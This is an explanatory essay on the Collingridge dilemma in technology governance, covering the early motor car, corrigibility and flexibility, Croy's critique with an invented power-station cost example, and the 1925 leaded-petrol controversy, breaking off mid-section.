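# The Collingridge dilemma: why a technology is hard to steer both early and late

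## The dilemma as Collingridge stated it in 1980

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem in governing technology. While a technology is new and few people use it, its makers and regulators can change it easily, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. Once it has spread, the harm is clear, but changing the technology takes years and is expensive because factories, laws and daily habits have grown up around it. The dilemma is a basic reference point in technology assessment, the field that tries to judge how a technology will affect society, ideally early enough to influence the technology.

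David Collingridge, a British scholar at the Technology Policy Unit of the University of Aston in Birmingham, set out the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and called it the dilemma of control. According to the legal scholar Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Collingridge drew mainly on the troubles with nuclear power and the major sources of air and water pollution in the 1960s and 1970s, and used the history of the motor car as a longer example. He followed the book with *Critical Decision Making* (1982); *Technology in the Policy Process* (1983), on nuclear power; *Science Speaks to Power* (1986, with Colin Reeve), on the part experts play in policy; and *The Management of Scale* (1992), on the mistakes of big organisations. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation often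 cite the dilemma but engage rather little with his arguments.

### The statement and its logical form

Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's unwanted effects, people have to know that it does or will do harm, and they have to be able to change it in a way that avoids the harm. These two conditions tend not to hold at the same time. Controlling a technology is difficult, he wrote, "and not rarely impossible", because in its early stages, when it can be controlled, people cannot know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify controlling it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

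Collingridge's wording is more careful than most summaries of it. "Not rarely impossible" allows for many cases in which control is only difficult. His claim about the early stage is that too little is known to warrant control, which is weaker than saying that nobody suspects the harm. Someone may guess correctly in time and still have too little evidence to make a government or a firm act.

Collingridge kept calling this a dilemma but never laid it out as one. The philosopher Marvin Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, did it for him, using a form that logicians call a constructive dilemma: either A or B; if A, then C; if B, then D; therefore C or D. Slightly shortened, Croy's version runs like this:

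1. Either a technology is at an early stage, when nobody knows what to change, or it is at a late stage, when change is expensive, difficult and slow.
2. If it is at an early stage, control is not possible.
3. If it is at a late stage, control is not feasible.
4. Therefore control is either not possible or not feasible.

Croy also gave a second version, about the strategies open to anyone who wants control:

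1. Anyone who tries to control a technology either predicts its consequences early or reacts to them as they unfold.
2. Early prediction fails, because such predictions are unreliable.
3. Late reaction fails, because a developed technology is rigid.
4. Therefore the attempt fails either way.

The labels "prediction horn", for the early half of the problem, and "control horn", for the late half, are Collingridge's own.

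Both arguments are valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Better forecasting would challenge premise 2 of the strategic version. Collingridge thought that most attempts to escape the dilemma had taken this approach and were doomed. He chose instead to challenge premise 3 by keeping technologies easy to change. One can also deny, as Croy did, that the two options in premise 1 are the only ones, since a technology may spend years in a middle period when people know something about its effects and can still make some changes to it.

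The reconstruction is stronger than the original, because it replaces "difficult, and not rarely impossible" with certain failure at both stages. It also needs a line between early and late, which Collingridge did not draw precisely, as Liebert and Schmidt (2010) point out in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*. They identify three assumptions behind the argument: one about time (technologies pass from an early phase to a late one), one about knowledge, and one about who has the power to intervene.

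### The motor car in 1908

Collingridge used the car as an example. By his account, people in 1908 could easily have changed its design and use, but they could not have foreseen air pollution, lead in petrol, the drain on non-renewable resources or the effects on social life. Seventy years later, people knew about these effects but could do little about them.

We can check the first half against the parliamentary record of that year. According to Hansard (1908), the official report of debates in the British Parliament, Lord Willoughby asked the House of Lords on 29 July 1908 to do something about the car. His main complaint was dust. Cars threw it up in clouds from roads of loose broken stone, and a market gardener at Brentford had told a Royal Commission that it ruined his produce. Willoughby had also counted 932 motor accidents in the newspapers of 1907, with 215 people killed, and he worried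 about horse-breeding and the army's supply of horses. He did not mention exhaust fumes or oil supplies. He made one social forecast, that nothing would set "the poor against the rich" so much as driving through villages and smothering people in mud and dust. Only the rich had cars then, and the prediction became much less relevant once ownership spread.

Flink's *Car Culture* records that by 1903 Americans commonly believed the car would soon replace the horse. But they could not see what a country full of cars would be like. Britain had about 8,000 cars at the start of the twentieth century and 21 million at the end, according to Tring Local History Museum's *Roads, and Those in Tring*. In 1908 Lord Montagu of Beaulieu, who championed motorists in the Lords, put the number at roughly 60,000. Some harms come from the number of cars, and 60,000 gave little sign of them. Even when people could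 see an effect, it was hard to tell how much of it cars had caused. In July 1908 an MP asked about the cost of maintaining main roads, which had risen in some counties by as much as 60 per cent in six years. The responsible minister replied that he could not say how much of the rise was due to motor traffic, according to Hansard.

The car's design could still be changed. In the Commons, one MP wanted the government to warn manufacturers that after a certain date it would not register any car able to exceed twenty miles an hour. Another, Harold Cox, suggested banning from public highways any vehicle capable of more than fifteen (Hansard, 20 July). Such a limit, in the year of the first Model T Ford, would have produced a different car.

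Still, Parliament faced resistance to controlling motor cars. Willoughby complained that motorists had every social and financial influence on their side and that fashionable society was helping them to defeat the police. Montagu warned that drastic legislation would hurt many workers and a large amount of capital. The government did nothing that session. Its spokesman hoped that delay would bring agreement, so that a new law would be permanent and "not have to be tinkered with continually". Collingridge would have advised passing a law and expecting to revise it. The example supports him on foresight and on the openness of the design, but it also shows that a legislature may decline to act early on harms that everybody already admits.

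### How a technology becomes entrenched

Between 1908 and 1980, the car became entrenched. Other technologies, firms and habits came to depend on it, so changing the car meant changing them too. This dependence built up without a single decisive moment.

At the end of the nineteenth century, very little depended on which engine design a car used. Three main types were competing, according to *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*, and a maker who chose the wrong one lost a workshop's worth of investment. Petrol won, and fuel suppliers and mechanics began to adapt their trades to it.

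Dust then forced a choice between adapting the car to the road and adapting the road to the car. An officer of the motorists' own associations called dust the chief cause of feeling against the car, in a list of topics printed in Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* (1905). The Royal Commission favoured adapting the road. It recommended abolishing the limit of twenty miles an hour for light cars and taxing cars more heavily to improve the roads, as *No Speed Limit for Motor Cars* (1906) reported. By 1912 a newspaper piece, *The Dust Nuisance*, treated the question as closed. It declared that "The roads must suit the traffic" and described dustless surfaces all over the country, which special motor taxes had largely paid for. The remedy worked, but it also gave the country a road network that suited fast cars and tied the money for roads to the number of people who drove.

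The dependence then spread to things that are not technologies. Shopkeepers and employers moved to places that people could reach by car. Ball's *Predicting the traffic jam not the automobile* gives the example of the edge-of-town retail park. Families bought houses far from a railway station. Each of these decisions was sensible by itself, and each assumed that people would travel by car.

By the end of the sequence, the cost of altering the car includes the cost of altering the engines, fuel pumps, refineries, road layouts, suburbs and working hours that people have adapted to it. Nobody can move first without loss, because manufacturers will not build cars for a fuel that garages don't sell, and garages will not stock it until there are cars that use it. No single firm or ministry controls all the pieces. Liebert and Schmidt compare an entrenched technology to a train on a track, but note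 that the image comes close to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic regardless of what people want.

In Parson's restatement, a technology is hard to control late because groups with an interest in its continuance have gathered around it and obstruct change. This mechanism is separate from interdependence, though the two usually arrive together. A tightly connected system would be expensive to change even if everybody agreed on the change, while a lobby can block a change that would be technically easy. Money and engineering time can deal with interdependence, but dealing with a lobby takes political power.

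Genus and Stirling describe other obstacles that Collingridge saw besides entrenchment. Competition narrows the options, because rival firms or countries race to perfect the same design and stop looking at alternatives. Experts committed to a technology shield it from criticism. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts, a pattern Collingridge called the hedging circle. Energy planners expect demand to grow and consider a shortage the worst possible mistake, so they build generously. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more, which makes the forecast look correct, and the planners build again.

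### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The prediction side of the dilemma depends on a view about the kind of choice people face when a technology is new. Decision theorists distinguish three kinds, and a village council considering whether to tar its dusty main street in 1908 faced all of them.

Under *risk*, the council knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Montagu told the Lords that an average year had only fifty dusty days, or about one in seven. If dust were the only consideration, tar would be worth laying when its yearly cost was less than fifty times the nuisance of one dusty day.

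Under *uncertainty*, the council knows the possible outcomes but has no sound probabilities for them. The tar might last or it might wear through. Willoughby was sure that heavy wheels would soon destroy any special surface, but Montagu had seen excellent results in Hampshire, and there was too little experience to settle the matter.

Under *ignorance*, the council cannot even list the outcomes. Smooth roads would help fill the country with cars, which would cause harms nobody had listed. Collingridge held that the important choices about new technologies are of this third kind, which he called decisions under ignorance.

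This is why he rejected Bayesian decision theory as a guide to such choices. A Bayesian gives each possible outcome a probability and a value, revises the probabilities as evidence comes in, and picks the option with the highest expected value:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here the p's are the probabilities of the outcomes, which must add up to 1, and the v's are their values. The sum assumes that the list from 1 to n is complete. If the outcome that will matter most is missing, the result may be badly wrong without looking wrong. A Bayesian can reply that one should add an entry for "something nobody has thought of" and give it a probability too. The probabilities then cover every outcome, but it is hard to see what value to give that entry, and the ranking of the options may depend on it.

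Croy noticed that Collingridge used the word "ignorance" in two senses. In formal decision theory, it means that one cannot know all the possible future states of the world. In Collingridge's discussion of real technologies, it has a milder meaning, that one cannot predict the consequences well enough to justify control. The car of 1908 easily fits the milder sense. It fits the formal one less certainly, because Londoners knew foul air from coal smoke and could have imagined it, though they had no good reason to expect it from cars. The prediction horn of the dilemma requires only the milder sense. Collingridge's rejection of Bayesian methods requires the formal one, because a person who can list the outcomes, however vaguely, can at least begin a Bayesian calculation.

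### Popper, Lindblom and a problem to be solved

Collingridge's quarrel with Bayesian methods drew on the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists can never prove a theory true; they can only test it and drop it when it fails. Collingridge applied this fallibilism to decisions. He argued that nobody can justify a decision, in the sense of showing in advance that it is right, because people inevitably make mistakes. They can, however, criticise a decision and keep looking for evidence against it after they have taken it. He opposed what he called the justificationist school, which counts a decision as rational only if its makers can fully justify it. Genus and Stirling add the political objection that demanding full justification puts pressure on officials and experts to hide what they do not know.

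Collingridge took his account of how governments might act on that view from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. In a famous 1959 article, "The Science of 'Muddling Through'", Lindblom described policy as a series of fairly small changes to existing arrangements. The people a policy affects keep adjusting to one another, and their objections help to prevent the worst mistakes of central planning. This incrementalism suits a fallibilist because small steps lead to small errors and leave time to notice them. Collingridge drew from it the rule to avoid decisions that cannot be taken incrementally. The rule is demanding, and would be hard to follow when building a large nuclear power station.

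In his preface, Collingridge called "can we control our technology?" one of the most pressing questions of the time, and he spends the rest of the book trying to show that we can. Readers who know only the famous sentence often take the dilemma to mean that control is hopeless. Liebert and Schmidt grant that it can suggest pessimism about control, but stress that Collingridge went on to criticise the dilemma and propose ways of keeping a technology controllable. Parson thinks that history clearly refutes the extreme reading, on which control is impossible, but that the tension between knowing and controlling is real and widespread.

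Collingridge accepted the prediction problem and worked on the control problem. Even if people cannot foresee the harm, they can still prefer decisions that are quick and cheap to correct, a property he called corrigibility. The proposal depends on his claim, spelled out in 1982, that one can judge how flexible a system is by examining the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with the world around it. On this view, a council in 1908 could not have foreseen smog, but it could have asked how hard it would be to reverse its decision.

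## Collingridge's remedies: decisions that are easy to correct

Collingridge focused on making technologies easier to change, partly because he thought better forecasting would not help. Under ignorance, a forecaster does not know all the possible outcomes, and refining the probabilities of the known ones does not reveal the rest.

He had another reason, which goes back to his thesis at Aston, *The fallibilist theory of value and its application to decision making* (Collingridge, 1979). There he complained that standard theories of decision need far more facts than people usually have when they must decide. He also argued that values, like forecasts, can turn out wrong, because a value judgement has factual consequences and facts can count against it. A council might tar its main street because it rates clean air above quiet, then discover when the traffic speeds up that it had never really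 meant to give up quiet. A perfect traffic forecast might not have prevented that mistake. Since any decision may prove wrong, he concluded that people should favour decisions they can easily reverse, and he set out to measure reversibility.

Collingridge still thought people could learn from the past. As Genus and Stirling read him, the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes may concern a class of similar decisions, even when nobody yet has experience of the technology in question. An engineer who has never seen a particular design of dam may know quite well how dams of that size tend to turn out. So Collingridge stopped trying to predict the effects of a particular new technology, but he still made rougher predictions about which sorts of decision go badly wrong.

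### What makes a mistake cheap

Collingridge's central term is corrigibility. A decision is highly corrigible if people could discover quickly and cheaply that it was a mistake, the mistake would do little damage in the meantime, and they could repair that damage quickly and cheaply. A council that tars two hundred yards of its street and waits for a winter to pass has made a far more corrigible decision than one that signs a twenty-year contract to tar every road in the district with the same tar.

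The parts fit together roughly as follows, though the notation is not Collingridge's:

cost of a mistake = M + E × (t₁ + t₂) + C

M is what people spend on looking for the mistake. E is the error cost for each year the mistake stands, t₁ is the time it takes to discover the mistake, and t₂ is the time it takes to correct it. C is the control cost, the expense of applying the remedy. Increasing M is worthwhile if it shortens t₁ enough, particularly when E is large.

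Collingridge gave a lot of weight to the search for mistakes, which he called monitoring and described as "scrutiny of a decision's real consequences with the aim of finding error". Croy stresses that monitoring is different from evaluating whether a technology works. A council that measures dust before and after tarring learns whether the tar reduces dust. To monitor the decision, it would also have to count accidents, talk to the shopkeepers and look at what the rain washes into the stream. Collingridge wanted such scrutiny to continue as public debate, even about entrenched technologies, and he accepted that it would sometimes mean reversing deep commitments.

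Monitoring does not lead to correction if the people who find a mistake cannot get anybody to act on it. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how institutions keep control over the AI systems they adopt, lists four other requirements, which are a way to record the evidence, access to a responsible authority, a reasoned reply that others can review, and practical power to carry out the decision. An advisory panel does not meet these requirements if its findings never reach the people who control the contracts. An authority can meet them even if it decides to keep the system, provided that it examines the evidence, documents its reasons and leaves the decision open to revision.

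Control cost is harder to plan for, because people often cannot know in advance what the remedy will be. For such cases, Collingridge advised choosing options with low fixed costs, since that money is lost if the project turns out to be a mistake. A council that hires a tar cart by the day can stop the next day, but one that has bought a cart and built a depot for it has to write off both if it stops.

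He also recommended choosing technologies that are insensitive to error, meaning that people can find and remedy a wrong choice quickly, and that its costs, compared with those of the right choice, "make little difference to the final pay-off". Two brands of tar at similar prices would be an example. A technology that is insensitive in this sense may still fail often. *Big is Fragile* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2016), a chapter on large investment projects, distinguishes how easily a thing breaks from how easily people can restore it. A resettable electric fuse breaks easily but is soon working again, while a diamond is hard to break but the damage is permanent. Collingridge thought mistakes were inevitable, so his advice favours technologies that, like the fuse, are easy to restore.

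His last piece of advice was to keep options open, which he called flexibility. A society with several workable techniques does not depend on any one of them. Options can disappear without anybody deciding to give them up, and Collingridge called time a "powerful closer of options". For example, if a council tars all its roads, the workers who knew how to maintain the old surface may have retired ten years later.

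### Why he thought these were the same advice

Collingridge claimed that making decisions that are easy to correct, choosing systems that are easy to control and keeping future options open are equivalent ways of deciding under ignorance. In *Critical Decision Making*, he explained control by describing a controller who steers a system through its surroundings. The controller receives signals about the system's behaviour and can adjust a few variables, but each adjustment takes time to work. Because he cannot predict how a system and its surroundings will interact, he cannot compare the future benefits of two systems and must choose by what he knows about the systems themselves. Collingridge concluded that the controller should prefer a system that responds quickly and loses little while it is off course.

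A driver in thick fog is in a similar position. She does not know what is on the road, but she can still prefer a car with good brakes. To respond to an obstacle, she needs somewhere else to steer, which is an open option, and steering there corrects an error. This is roughly why the three formulations mean the same thing.

Keeping options open makes a decision easier to correct only if the alternatives are readily available. A country may know how to generate electricity in five different ways and still need fifteen years to move from one to another. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge distinguished corrigibility, which is how easily people can fix specific errors, from controllability, which is how well and how quickly society can redirect a technology's whole development. A car manufacturer can recall a model with faulty brakes within months, but the recall gives the public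 no more say over the growth of traffic. Treating the two as equivalent seems sound for a single decision maker with a single system, but less so for a society in which the people who can correct the errors are not the people who suffer them.

Collingridge acknowledged that this kind of control is expensive. He wrote that people usually pay for corrigibility in high control costs, by which he seems to have meant the standing expense of being ready to correct mistakes, not the expense of a particular correction. He thought flexibility was generally about as expensive. The expense can be the upkeep of a second technique that nobody is currently using, or the salaries of monitoring staff. Often it is the loss of economies of scale, the savings that come from making or running things in large units.

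### The signs of an inflexible technology

If flexibility depends on the system itself, people should be able to recognise an inflexible technology before building it. Collingridge gave four signs of inflexibility: a long lead time, large units, high capital intensity and dependence on special infrastructure. He looked for them in system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle.

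Lead time is the delay between the decision and the working product. If it is ten years, nobody can learn from operating the technology during that time, and by then the need for it may have changed. People may also have ordered several more before the first one is running.

Unit size determines how small a step anyone can take. A water authority can try out one village well and dig the next one differently, but it has to build a whole dam before it can see how well the dam works. A system with few units also allows few trials, so a design fault may affect a large share of the supply before anyone has seen a second example.

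A capital-intensive technology requires most of its spending before it produces anything. This makes mistakes expensive and also weakens the case for stopping. Once the money is spent, the owners save only the running costs by closing the plant, and these may be low enough that even a bad plant is worth keeping open.

If a technology needs its own fuel supply, transport and trained staff, and none of these has another use, abandoning the technology means abandoning all of them. Such a technology is partly entrenched from the start, before any outside firms or habits have adapted to it.

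The four signs can apply outside heavy construction. Collingridge and Margetts studied the computerisation of the British social security system and argued that large government computing projects can show them too.

Collingridge granted that large, inflexible technologies may bring economies of scale once they are running, but objected that they respond slowly and are expensive to correct when the decision turns out to be wrong. He called these drawbacks diseconomies of scale. Ansar and colleagues make a similar argument about investment in general. They accept that economies of scale exist, but hold that big projects are exposed to uncertainty out of proportion to their size, so losses from surprises outweigh the savings. They support this with a dataset of 245 big dams. They also cite Motorola's Iridium satellite network, which went bankrupt within three years of its launch. Dams are only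 one kind of large project, and their disappointing record does not show that smaller schemes would have done better, but it is consistent with what Collingridge expected of large, inflexible technologies.

*Big is Fragile* also quotes the writer Nassim Taleb, who claims that detecting fragility is much easier than predicting the events that will expose it. This is close to Collingridge's view that one can judge flexibility without knowing the future. But the paper weakens the claim by warning that some minor source of fragility is likely to remain hidden in any system, and that hidden weaknesses in systems that experts design "will be the norm not the exception". Lead time and unit size are easy to read from a plan, but the plan may not reveal other weaknesses, so a system can show none of the four signs and still prove hard to correct.

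### Competition and the dogmatism of experts

Even when a technology is easy to change, the people in charge may not want to change it. Collingridge blamed some of this on competition, because the alternatives to a favoured design look worse every year that nobody works on them. He also blamed the dogmatism of experts, who he thought tend to be too optimistic and too technical, and to serve the large organisations and governments that commission their work.

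Dogmatism grows where scrutiny is secret, superficial or not independent. Genus and Stirling list the arrangements that Collingridge thought protected dogmatism. Some interests can pay for much more expertise than others. A few experts may dominate a field, as Robert Kehoe did with lead in the 1930s. Official secrecy can keep important facts from critics. Collingridge's answer was to stop expecting experts to agree. He saw nothing wrong with scientists advocating a policy, so long as others could criticise them. Genus and Stirling infer that governments should avoid favouring chosen technologies with subsidies and tax allowances, and should try to keep alternatives available.

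These proposals are less developed than his account of flexible hardware. In *The Management of Scale*, he wrote that learning by trial and error needs several interest groups that share power, each with a veto. A veto protects well against a reckless first step, but a group that profits from an existing mistake can use it to block correction. Genus and Stirling add that he did not say who counts as an affected party, or how weaker groups could gain influence over decisions. Some people may also want the features that make a technology inflexible. For example, a ministry that wants central control may prefer one huge plant to a hundred small ones.

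### An invented example: one large power station or ten small ones

This example uses invented figures to illustrate the price of flexibility. A utility expects that demand for new electricity will be either 1,000 megawatts (MW) or 300 MW. It can order one 1,000 MW station now for 4 billion, or it can order 100 MW units at 0.5 billion each as demand appears. The small units cost a quarter more per megawatt.

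| Demand | One large station | Small units | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 4 billion | 5 billion (ten units) | Small units cost 1 billion more |
| 300 MW | 4 billion | 1.5 billion (three units) | Small units save 2.5 billion |

The large station costs 4 billion whatever happens. If p is the probability of low demand, then:

expected cost of the small units = 1.5p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 3.5p

This is less than 4 when p is greater than 1/3.5, or about 29 per cent. So the small units have the lower expected cost even if high demand is twice as likely as low demand. To use this result, the utility only has to judge whether the chance of low demand is above 29 per cent, so it doesn't need a precise forecast.

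This calculation leaves out the cost of delay. If the utility waits for demand to appear before it orders a unit, some customers will go short while the unit is being built. Suppose these shortages cost another 1 billion in the high-demand case, bringing the cost of the small units in that case to 6 billion. The small units would then be cheaper on average only if the chance of low demand were above about 44 per cent.

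### Croy's objection

Croy argued in 1996 that Collingridge cannot justify this kind of calculation. One has to know the two levels of demand to reach the figure of 29 per cent, and needs at least a rough probability to act on it. Collingridge claims that neither is available for a new technology. But without them, Croy says, nobody can tell how much to spend on flexibility. A developer needs some way to decide this, because the whole budget cannot go to finding and correcting errors.

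The utility has this problem when it negotiates the price of the small units. If low demand has a 50 per cent chance, the units are worth buying at up to about 0.62 billion each. If the chance is 10 per cent, they are worth buying at up to about 0.43 billion each. The large station costs 0.4 billion for every 100 MW, so the flexible design is worth a premium of more than half in the first case and less than a tenth in the second, and the advice to be flexible does not help the utility determine which case applies.

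Croy made the same point about the car. If nobody in 1908 could foresee how cars would affect the air, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution or the damage it would do if uncorrected. M and E in the formula for the cost of a mistake would have been unknown. The value of being able to change a technology is hardest to estimate while the technology can still be changed.

Croy also thought that Collingridge relied too heavily on the fact that mistakes are inevitable, since they may be rare or trivial. If the lower level of demand in the example were 700 MW instead of 300, the small units would save only 0.5 billion in that case, and they would be the better choice only if that case were more than two-thirds likely. Speed can matter as well. Croy mentions the race to the moon and the search for a cure for AIDS as efforts in which a less flexible approach might be at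 least as reasonable.

Collingridge was just as doubtful about keeping options open. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number that remain is practically infinite, so it makes no sense to try to have as many as possible. A utility that builds a large power station can offer a smelting company a big supply of power, which the owner of three small units can't. People want more *desirable* options, and to know which will be desirable they have to make predictions.

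This argument seems weaker than the one about cost, because some options are useful in almost any future. After building three small units, the utility still has 2.5 billion unspent, and it needs little foresight to know that it will find a use for the money. That is still a prediction, though a very safe one. Croy's objection refutes the claim that flexibility can replace prediction, but it doesn't show that choosing a flexible design requires as much prediction as choosing an inflexible one, and in the example it requires much less.

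de Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different path. To design a technology that people can adapt, the designers need some idea of the problems it will have to adapt to, so the prediction problem comes back. In practice, she says, flexibility often shrinks to periodic evaluation, with little real ability to change anything. She adds a kind of harm that correction cannot deal with. A large quantum computer might be able to defeat the security protocols that protect data today, and no amount of adaptability in the machine's design would fully remove that risk. In Collingridge's terms, the error cost could be very high before anybody had a chance to apply a remedy.

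### Can a rule about regret avoid the need for prediction?

A defender of Collingridge could reply that some decision rules, such as minimising the largest regret, do not need probabilities. Regret is the difference between what a choice cost and what the best choice would have cost, given what actually happened. If the utility builds the large station, its largest regret is the 2.5 billion it wastes when demand is low. If it chooses small units, its largest regret is the extra 1 billion it pays when demand is high. The rule therefore selects the small units without an estimate of how likely low demand is.

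This answers half of Croy's objection, but the utility still has to list the possible outcomes and the cost of each to apply the rule. If the lower level of demand is 700 MW, the largest regret from the large station falls to 0.5 billion. The largest regret from the small units is still 1 billion, so the rule now selects the large station. The utility therefore has to know how far demand might fall, even if it needs no probabilities.

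An outcome that nobody has listed can do more damage. Suppose demand reaches 1,000 MW and the utility builds its ten small units, but doctors then find that the fumes are harmful and every unit needs a filter costing 0.3 billion. The small units now cost 8 billion in total and the large station would have cost 4 billion, so the regret is 4 billion. If the planners had thought of this outcome, they would have chosen the large station under the rule. If they had also thought of an equally expensive fault in the large station, they might have gone back to the small units.

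Feduzi and Runde discuss the same gap in Bayesian decision theory in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns*. They relate unknown unknowns, the possibilities a decision maker has not thought of, to the difficulty of constructing an appropriate state space, the list of ways the world might turn out. This is just as difficult for someone who minimises regret. Minimising regret helps under uncertainty, where the list is complete and only the probabilities are missing. Under strict ignorance, its answer depends on which possibilities the planners happened to think of.

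### Croy's own proposal

Croy wanted to keep corrigibility, but he thought Collingridge had asked for too much by recommending it for every technology. He thought a weaker rule, that some of the alternatives under development should always be corrigible, would be easier to defend.

The rule follows from his view that knowledge comes in degrees. If people know nothing about where a technology will lead, they have no reason to prefer any path, including a corrigible one, and might as well choose at random or divide the money equally. If they know very little, they should pursue a varied set of alternatives, including corrigible ones because these are as likely to succeed as any others. As more of their predictions turn out to be right, the arguments for particular paths become stronger and variety matters less. Once experience has shown the dangers, people can point to them to justify paying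 for corrigibility or developing a technology slowly.

Croy thought many technologies, perhaps most, are in the middle of this range. He gave the example of the electric car in 1990. Nobody could predict all the effects of its adoption, but after eighty years of motoring, people could predict much more than they could about the car in 1908.

Croy applied this idea to computers in teaching. Some developers were building expert systems, programs that take decisions in place of a teacher. One of these eventually replaced the graduate assistants who had been marking students' work. Others were building decision support systems, which give teachers information and leave the decisions to them. Croy judged the support systems easier to correct, because teachers can adapt to an unusual student or classroom in a way that the programs of the time could not. He asked developers to put as much effort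 into support systems as into expert systems, and to begin monitoring early for effects on educational values such as privacy, cooperation and equal opportunity. His reason was that earlier teaching technologies, such as television and programmed textbooks, had often disappointed people and had threatened some of those values.

The invented utility could follow the same approach by first building two small units for 1 billion and watching demand. If demand stops at 300 MW, it adds one more unit and has spent 1.5 billion. If demand heads for 1,000 MW, it can still order the large station, bringing the total to 5 billion, the same as for ten small units but with 200 MW to spare. These figures again leave out the cost of delay, which would matter more here because the large station starts later.

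Croy's rule is more modest than Collingridge's and easier to follow, perhaps too easy. He does not say how many corrigible alternatives are enough, so a government could satisfy the rule with one small, poorly funded project. Competition would tend to produce that result anyway, because money moves to the leading design.

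## Leaded petrol: an early warning and a late removal

Collingridge listed lead in petrol among the effects of the car that nobody could have foreseen in 1908. He was right, since petrol contained no lead then. American companies began adding it in 1923, and within two years several scientists had warned them that it might poison the public. Leaded petrol therefore tests the dilemma's claim that a technology's effects are hard to predict early more severely than the early car does, because the warning came before much depended on the product.

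### Why companies added lead

An engine gets more work from a gallon of petrol if it compresses the mixture of petrol and air more before the spark. When engineers tried this in the 1910s, the engines began to knock. The mixture burned sixty or seventy times too fast and made a noise that drivers took for a fault. Charles Kettering of General Motors described the search for a cure at a government conference, transcribed in the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925).

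His team found that 3 per cent iodine in the fuel stopped the knock, and so did 2 per cent aniline, a chemical used in dyes, but nobody could supply enough of either. A blend with 40 per cent benzol also worked. In 1921 the team tried tetraethyl lead, a liquid that dissolves in petrol, and found that about one part in 1,300 was enough. The lead fouled the spark plugs, so they added a bromine compound that carried it out through the exhaust and into the street.

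Lead was the most convenient way to prevent engine knock, but not the only one. Kettering said that alcohols and some heavier petrols also allowed high compression without knocking, though he did not think they could replace ordinary petrol in bulk. Kovarik (1994) argues in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* that the company chose lead over viable alternatives.

In 1925 leaded petrol was still easy to abandon. Kettering explained that his company needed a way to distribute the fuel before it could usefully redesign its engines, and it had converted only a few for testing. Filling stations could go back to ordinary petrol.

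### Deaths in the factories

Leaded petrol went on sale on 1 February 1923, and the danger to factory workers appeared quickly. In October 1924 five men died at a Standard Oil plant at Bayway, New Jersey. Others had died at a du Pont works and at General Motors' plant in Dayton, Ohio. The victims became delirious, and newspapers began writing about "looney gas". At the 1925 conference Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau counted 11 deaths and 149 poisonings. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, put the deaths at 11 to 15.

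The companies had known they were handling a poison but watched for the wrong symptoms. Thomas Midgley, a vice president of the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which sold the additive, said that his managers had looked for the usual signs of lead poisoning. With this unfamiliar form of lead, those signs did not appear until a man was already seriously ill.

The company suspended sales on 5 May 1925, and the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, held the conference fifteen days later. He said that no federal law allowed him to stop the sale, even if the additive proved harmful. Henderson replied that if petrol were a food, the government would already have that power. States and cities could act, but their rules differed. New York City had banned leaded petrol, while New York State had banned only the concentrated fluid, so a driver who filled up legally in Buffalo could break the law by driving to Manhattan.

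### What the scientists said in 1925

Many of the doctors at the conference accepted that careful factories could make the additive fairly safely. They worried more about the exhaust. Henderson estimated the dose from measurements of carbon monoxide that he and a colleague had made in New York streets:

1. An engine burning leaded petrol would give off about 1.4 milligrams of lead with each litre of carbon monoxide.
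2. Street air contained about one part of carbon monoxide in 10,000.
3. A man breathes 4,000 to 5,000 litres of air in ten hours, which would contain nearly half a litre of the gas.
4. He would therefore breathe in roughly half a milligram of lead a day.

Henderson cited an authority who thought that one milligram of lead a day would almost certainly cause distinct poisoning. Henderson's own estimate was rough. He acknowledged that some of the lead would stay in the car's silencer, but he also expected lead dust to hang in the air longer than the gas.

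Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that if all the petrol Kettering expected Americans to burn in the following year contained lead, engines would scatter about 50,000 tons of it over the country. This is consistent with Kettering's forecast of 15 billion gallons, since the three cubic centimetres of additive in each gallon contained about three grams of lead. Aub was not certain that this would poison anyone, but he thought the companies should have to prove that it would not.

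Alice Hamilton, also of Harvard and a leading expert on industrial poisons, said that lead accumulates slowly and seldom causes striking symptoms. She asked how anyone could control conditions across a whole country the way an employer can in a factory. She also thought chemists could find a substitute for lead. In the First World War, British aircraft makers used a solvent that killed 12 workers, and their chemists replaced it in 1917, when Britain badly needed planes.

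Frank Howard, speaking for the companies, called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God" that might make a gallon of petrol go 50 per cent further. He thought giving it up because of fears would be an unheard-of blunder. Robert Kehoe, a physiologist who studied the additive for the companies, promised that they would stop selling it if anyone showed an actual danger to the public.

The head of industrial hygiene in Pennsylvania's state government also argued against a ban. He said doctors could find out whether leaded petrol harmed garage workers only by studying workers who handled it, so sales should continue during the inquiry. On this argument, people must be exposed before anyone can measure the effect, which is the prediction horn in practice. Haven Emerson of Columbia University answered that researchers could test the fuel in selected garages without selling it to everybody.

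Henderson also predicted that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed the harm, according to the European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. He described the control horn of the dilemma 55 years before Collingridge did.

The conference asked Cumming to appoint seven experts to report by the following January. An early draft of the resolution included a demand that sales stop until then. After the company objected, the delegates instead praised the company's own decision to suspend sales.

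### Seven months of evidence

The seven experts' study was well designed for its time. Their researchers examined 252 men in Ohio, where some garages and bus or van fleets had used leaded petrol since 1923. They compared drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol with others who did not, and added a group from factories with a known lead problem. The examining doctors did not know which group a man belonged to. The researchers measured lead in the men's faeces and counted stippled red blood cells, a sign that the body has absorbed lead.

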